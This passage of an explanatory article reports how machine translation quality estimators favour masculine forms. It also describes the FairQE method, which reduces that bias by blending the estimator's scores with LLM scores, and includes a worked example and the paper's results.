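COMETKiwi 23 XXL made the fewest errors and was slightly better on women when the cue was in the same sentence. It is also the model that filtered out more feminine translations, so a model that is accurate on clear cases may still prefer one gender in ambiguous ones. When it scored Google Translate's output instead of human translations, its advantage for women disappeared and the ratio was 1.62.

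The high ratios in the last column may come partly from the machine-translated context used in the test. For the first four estimators, Zaranis and colleagues translated the previous sentence with NLLB-200 and added it to the translation being scored. With COMETKiwi 22, adding the previous sentence in English instead gave more errors (28%) but a ratio of only 0.84. The translated sentence helped mostly when the person was a man, and the team suspects that it pushed the estimator towards masculine forms.

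An estimator can also look fair because gender doesn't affect its scores. Mistral 7B, an LLM prompted to give scores, had an average ratio of 0.996 on ambiguous sentences. But when the previous sentence specified the gender, the model gave the right and wrong translations the same score 85% of the time. GPT-4o did so 38% of the time. The table counts these ties as errors.

Other researchers have since built *GAMBIT+* (2025), a challenge set for testing quality estimators for gender bias.

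### Correcting the estimator

*FairQE*, published in 2026, adjusts an existing estimator's scores instead of retraining it. It uses an LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, alongside the estimator:

1. The LLM looks for words that refer to people and decides whether the source gives their gender.
2. It writes versions of the translation with other genders, including a neutral one.
3. The estimator scores the original translation and all the new versions. The LLM also scores the original, with instructions to treat valid genders equally and to penalise wrong ones.
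4. The framework blends the two scores, giving the LLM more weight when the estimator appears more biased.

The estimated bias *B* combines two measures. For an ambiguous source, *b*<sub>amb</sub> is the gap between the estimator's highest and lowest scores for the different versions. For a source that gives the gender, *b*<sub>exp</sub> measures how far the estimator prefers a version with the wrong gender. The final score is

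*B* = 5*b*<sub>amb</sub> + 5*b*<sub>exp</sub>

*w* = *B* / (1 + *B*)

*q*<sub>final</sub> = *w* × *q*<sub>LLM</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *q*<sub>estimator</sub>

Suppose an estimator scores the masculine version of an ambiguous sentence 0.86, the feminine version 0.82 and the neutral version 0.80. Then *b*<sub>amb</sub> is 0.06, *B* is 0.3 and *w* is 0.3/1.3 = 0.23. If the LLM scores both the masculine and feminine versions 0.88, their final scores are 0.865 and 0.834. The gap shrinks from 0.040 to 0.031, so the estimator's bias toward the masculine version is reduced but not eliminated.

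In the paper's tests with COMETKiwi 22, the average ratio of feminine to masculine scores rose from 0.9851 to 0.9936, closing more than half of the gap to 1. When the source gave the gender, the share of pairs in which the correct translation scored higher rose from 55.3% to 74.0% in Hindi. In Arabic and German, it was already at least 95% and rose by less than three points. The scores' average correlation with human judgments of English-German translations in general also rose, from 0.743 to 0.812. An LLM-based estimator without the correction reached 0.830, so the LLM's own quality estimates may explain much of that gain.

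The correction helped neutral wording less. With COMETKiwi 22, neutral translations still scored about 2% to 3% lower than gendered ones in German, Spanish and Italian, even though the source didn't specify a gender. The method also needs several LLM calls for each sentence with a gender cue, which could make it expensive for filtering millions of training pairs. The experiments only compare scores, so they don't show whether selecting translations or training data with the corrected scores would give users more accurate feminine forms.
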